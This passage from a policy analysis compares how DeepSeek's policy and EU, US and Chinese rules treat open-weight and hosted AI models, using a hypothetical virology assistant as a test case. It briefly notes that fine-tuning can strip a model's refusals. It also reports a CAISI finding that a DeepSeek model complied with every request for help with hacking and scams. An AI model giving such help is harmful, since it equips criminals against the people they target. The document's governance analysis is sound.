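4. It publishes the weights if the modified versions stay below a limit that it set in advance.

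The company can make a leak in step 3 less likely by choosing the specialists carefully. It needs the strongest evidence before step 4, which it cannot reverse.

A general rule also needs a way to assign models to tiers. Computing power is the easiest measure, because developers can estimate it before training and cannot easily hide it. But it does not reflect data restrictions. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* had the same amount of pretraining, so a limit based on computing power would treat them alike, although only the unfiltered ones had learned the dangerous biology. Tests of ability can distinguish them, but the results depend on how hard the testers try. A regulator could therefore use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide how openly each may be released.

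### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Each provider has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
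- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from AI training;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory, which makes sense because nobody can reconstruct the training data from the weights. The summary describes the data the developer used, but it does not have to detail which dangerous papers a filter removed.

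The Commission does not consider a licence "free and open-source" if it restricts commercial use or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify, but Kimi K3's probably does not, because of its terms for large hosts.

Open models lose the exemption if they pose "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models, whether hosted or open, must test them (including against deliberate attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

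A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Its safety chapter covers the same four categories of risk as DeepSeek's policy and also requires a safety margin. Its list of possible safeguards includes all three kinds of restriction:

- The developer can filter the training data.
- It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and filter requests and answers.
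- It can widen access in stages, for instance by withholding the weights at first.

The Code requires developers to choose safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and to take their release plans into account. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to matching the experimental results. A company that signed the Code could rely partly on refusals for a hosted virology assistant, but could hardly do so for one whose weights it has published. However, the Code does not set an acceptable level of risk, and companies can decline to sign it. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

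To follow the Code's copyright chapter, developers must also respect robots.txt files, avoid piracy websites and take technical measures against infringing answers. The developer of an open model cannot rely on an output filter to prevent such answers, so it needs measures such as removing duplicates from the training data or using the Goldfish loss, which was used to train Apertus.

The Act has two gaps that matter for open models. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally counts as its new provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes a model dangerous this way will rarely have a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it can generate text, speech, images or video, so these duties may not apply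 to a model trained only on viral proteins.

The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, which would end a hosted service but leave existing copies of an open model in use.

### The United States

The US government tests new models before release under a voluntary framework of August 2026. Companies that take part can learn of problems in time to correct them, but a determined developer can publish without a test. A voluntary test also cannot delay a release, and Moonshot kept to its timetable for Kimi K3 after AISI and CAISI published their findings.

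Export controls are compulsory, and the government has used them in two ways. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes two exceptions to the rule, one for published weights and one for hosted models weaker than the strongest open model. The department acknowledged that open models carried risks but judged that the benefits "currently outweigh" them. It withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

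The temporary order of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a more direct use of export controls. NCUSCR's *Open or Closed* describes it as the first time the government had controlled a leading model itself instead of the chips used to train it. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the order to the models' hacking ability. Anthropic could comply because all users depended on its service. The same order would have had no effect on copies of an open model that people abroad had already downloaded.

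Both uses of export controls therefore put more pressure on hosted models than on published ones, even though developers have less control over published models. A company could escape a rule like the one of January 2025 by publishing its weights, but few companies would give away their most valuable product for that reason alone.

American export controls also do not prevent Chinese companies from publishing models. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that after Kimi K3's launch, officials in Washington debated whether to restrict open-weight models as they already restrict chips. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites several CAISI reports to support the case for restrictions. In one, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS also objects that Chinese models reflect the Communist Party's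 views and that their developers copy American models and smuggle American chips.

These complaints require different rules. A ban on using Chinese models in sensitive systems could protect companies from flaws in the models, but not from criminals who use them for help with hacking. A rule for American hosting companies would affect more of those criminals, but only for models too large for them to run themselves.

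### China

Chinese law regulates hosted services more closely than weights. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to use lawfully obtained training data, respect copyright and prevent prohibited content. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These duties apply to the company that runs the service, so a developer that only publishes weights has fewer of them.

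The Chinese government officially supports open models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called in that speech for AI to remain secure and controllable. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the government's support might not last. Earlier in July 2026, according to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. One option was to forbid public release.

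On 16 October two ministries published a milder proposal, which would add 23 AI technologies, including some large models and agents, to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites criteria given by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. According to that account, the proposal covers a large model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3 would be covered because it has 2.8 trillion weights.

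How a covered model leaves the country then makes a large difference:

- Foreigners may use it through an API, an app or a website without an export licence.
- A developer who wants to publish it as open source gets a licence automatically, on reporting the export.
- Technology that is already public is outside the rules.
- Other transfers may require an ordinary licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology.

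A Chinese developer might therefore need permission to install a private model on a foreign bank's servers, but not to release it for anyone to download. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to prevent misuse, since a private transfer could strengthen one foreign competitor, while an open release spreads Chinese technology and builds influence. Officials present the draft as a way to protect national security and core technologies while keeping the country open, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

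The draft also links data restrictions to release. It would ban exports of models of any size trained on what China calls core data, which concerns national security and other vital interests, and restrict exports of those trained on important data, a broader category. Users can sometimes extract memorised training data from a model, so a government that wants to keep data secret has good reason to control the weights too. It is less clear how this would work for open models, because automatic approval leaves little time to check their training data.

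DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and obtained permission to publish models and license them abroad, according to the same account. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Even if the final rules keep automatic licences, developers would have to report each export of a covered model, and the ministries could later tighten the conditions. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) concludes that Beijing is letting open releases continue while making clear that it can stop them.

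Chinese support for openness may come with other conditions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* cites the Chinese academic Zhang Huibin, who calls powerful open models a "digital public good" for developing countries but is more explicit about these conditions than officials are.

### Rules that depend on the best open model

The table compares how four of these rules treat publication.

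| Rule | Which models face the strictest treatment | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Those that match leading hosted models in any category | Adds tests and conditions |
| EU AI Act | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Removes two documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk |
| US export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn | Unpublished models with at least 10²⁶ operations | Removed the control |
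| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Models trained on core data | An automatic licence for open source |

Three of the rules also become looser as the best open model improves. DeepSeek's L1 tier covers everything weaker than the best open model, and the US rule of January 2025 exempted hosted models below the same threshold. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company does not have to protect a model against theft if someone has published the weights of a more capable one.

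Each exception is reasonable on its own, since guarding a model is of little use when anyone can download a better one. Together, they allow one developer's release to loosen the restrictions on other companies. If a developer anywhere publishes a model that is much better at virology than earlier open ones, DeepSeek can publish more models without extra checks and European companies can spend less on protecting theirs, even though none of them took part in the decision to publish.

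"More capable" also needs a careful definition. The new open model might be better overall but have had virology filtered from its training data. If a regulator compared only general ability, it could let a company neglect the security of a weaker model that knows far more about viruses. DeepSeek avoids this by comparing models separately in each risk category, and regulators could do the same.

### Are model weights protected speech?

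If the US government tried to ban open weights, it would have to deal with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which courts have applied to computer code. In the 1990s the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

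It is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to weights. Programmers write source code and can read each other's, but nobody writes the billions of numbers in a model or can learn much by reading them, so weights may be closer to a machine than to a text. But people cannot read the data in a music file either, and the law still protects the music. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study and criticise their work, which is a large part of the purpose of scientific publication.

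Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law concerned what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. A law against publishing models that can give detailed help with biological weapons might be upheld for the same reason. The government would still have to show that the law served an important purpose and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Evidence that data filtering works would matter, because a court might prefer requiring filtering to banning publication.

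A general ban on Chinese models would be harder to defend, especially if officials justified it by the political views in the models' answers. American courts are most suspicious of laws that target particular opinions. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but the Court relied on the danger that China could collect Americans' personal data. That argument could apply to a chatbot hosted in China, but it is much weaker for a downloaded model, which can run without sending anything to its developer.

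DeepSeek and Moonshot could claim little constitutional protection for what they do in China, but an American who wants to download, study or republish their models could claim more, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

The president would face another obstacle if he relied on emergency economic powers, because the law that grants them does not let him ban imports of "informational materials". Two federal courts blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020 partly because of this exception. Opponents of a model would argue that it is a tool, while its users would argue that it is information. Congress could avoid this dispute by passing a new law.

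### What a ban would leave out

One practical objection to a ban on Chinese open models is that lawful businesses would obey it but criminals would not, as Amodei argued in July. The Hugging Face case suggests that a ban could also take useful tools away from defenders.

A ban on publication would bind only developers in the country that passed it. American technology policy has long relied on controlling chokepoints such as advanced chips, and Just Security questions whether that approach is still a useful guide. Chip controls may delay new releases, but they cannot withdraw models that have already been released.

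This objection is strongest against rules meant to recall what is already public. It is weaker against rules for new models, because even a few months' delay can be useful, and against rules for hosting companies and repositories, which are easier to find than individual users. It does not apply to restrictions that organisations impose for their own protection, such as a hospital's rules on which models may read its patients' records, because these do not depend on criminals cooperating.

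### What the rules require of the virology assistant

Suppose the company trained the assistant's model itself, using more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model is better at virology than any other. The table shows what each set of rules would require. The first row assumes that the company has adopted DeepSeek's policy. The last row assumes that the company is based in China and that the draft becomes law.

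| Rules | Hosted version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | An assessment that takes account of its filters and account checks | A separate assessment without those filters, a documented safety margin and the committee's approval |
| European Union | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, protection against theft, full documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary | The same duties, except that protection against theft ends on publication; under the Code, safeguards that withstand fine-tuning |
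| United States | Voluntary testing, and possibly an order to exclude foreign users | Voluntary testing; the export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights |
| China | Training-data and content rules for a public service at home, but no export licence for foreign users | An automatic export licence if the model is covered, unless its training data puts it in a stricter category |

For the hosted version, the company could comply with the European rules by combining filters, refusals and account checks, and could still answer the vetted laboratory's questions. If it couldn't exclude users by nationality at short notice, it might have to suspend the whole service, as Anthropic did.

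A count of refused requests would be poor evidence about the published version under the European Code or DeepSeek's policy. The company would do better to filter virology from the training data, have specialists fine-tune the filtered model on virology papers, and show how much knowledge they recovered. It could then publish the filtered model and keep the full one as a hosted service for the laboratory.

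If the company instead trained a smaller model, using 10²⁴ operations for example, it could publish the weights in the EU under an open licence with only a copyright policy and a data summary, unless the Commission decided that the model posed a systemic risk. But a small model trained mainly on virology could contain more knowledge about viruses than a much larger general one. DeepSeek's policy would still place the smaller model in L3 if it matched the leading hosted models in biology, because the policy's tiers depend on what a model can do, not on the computing power used to train it.
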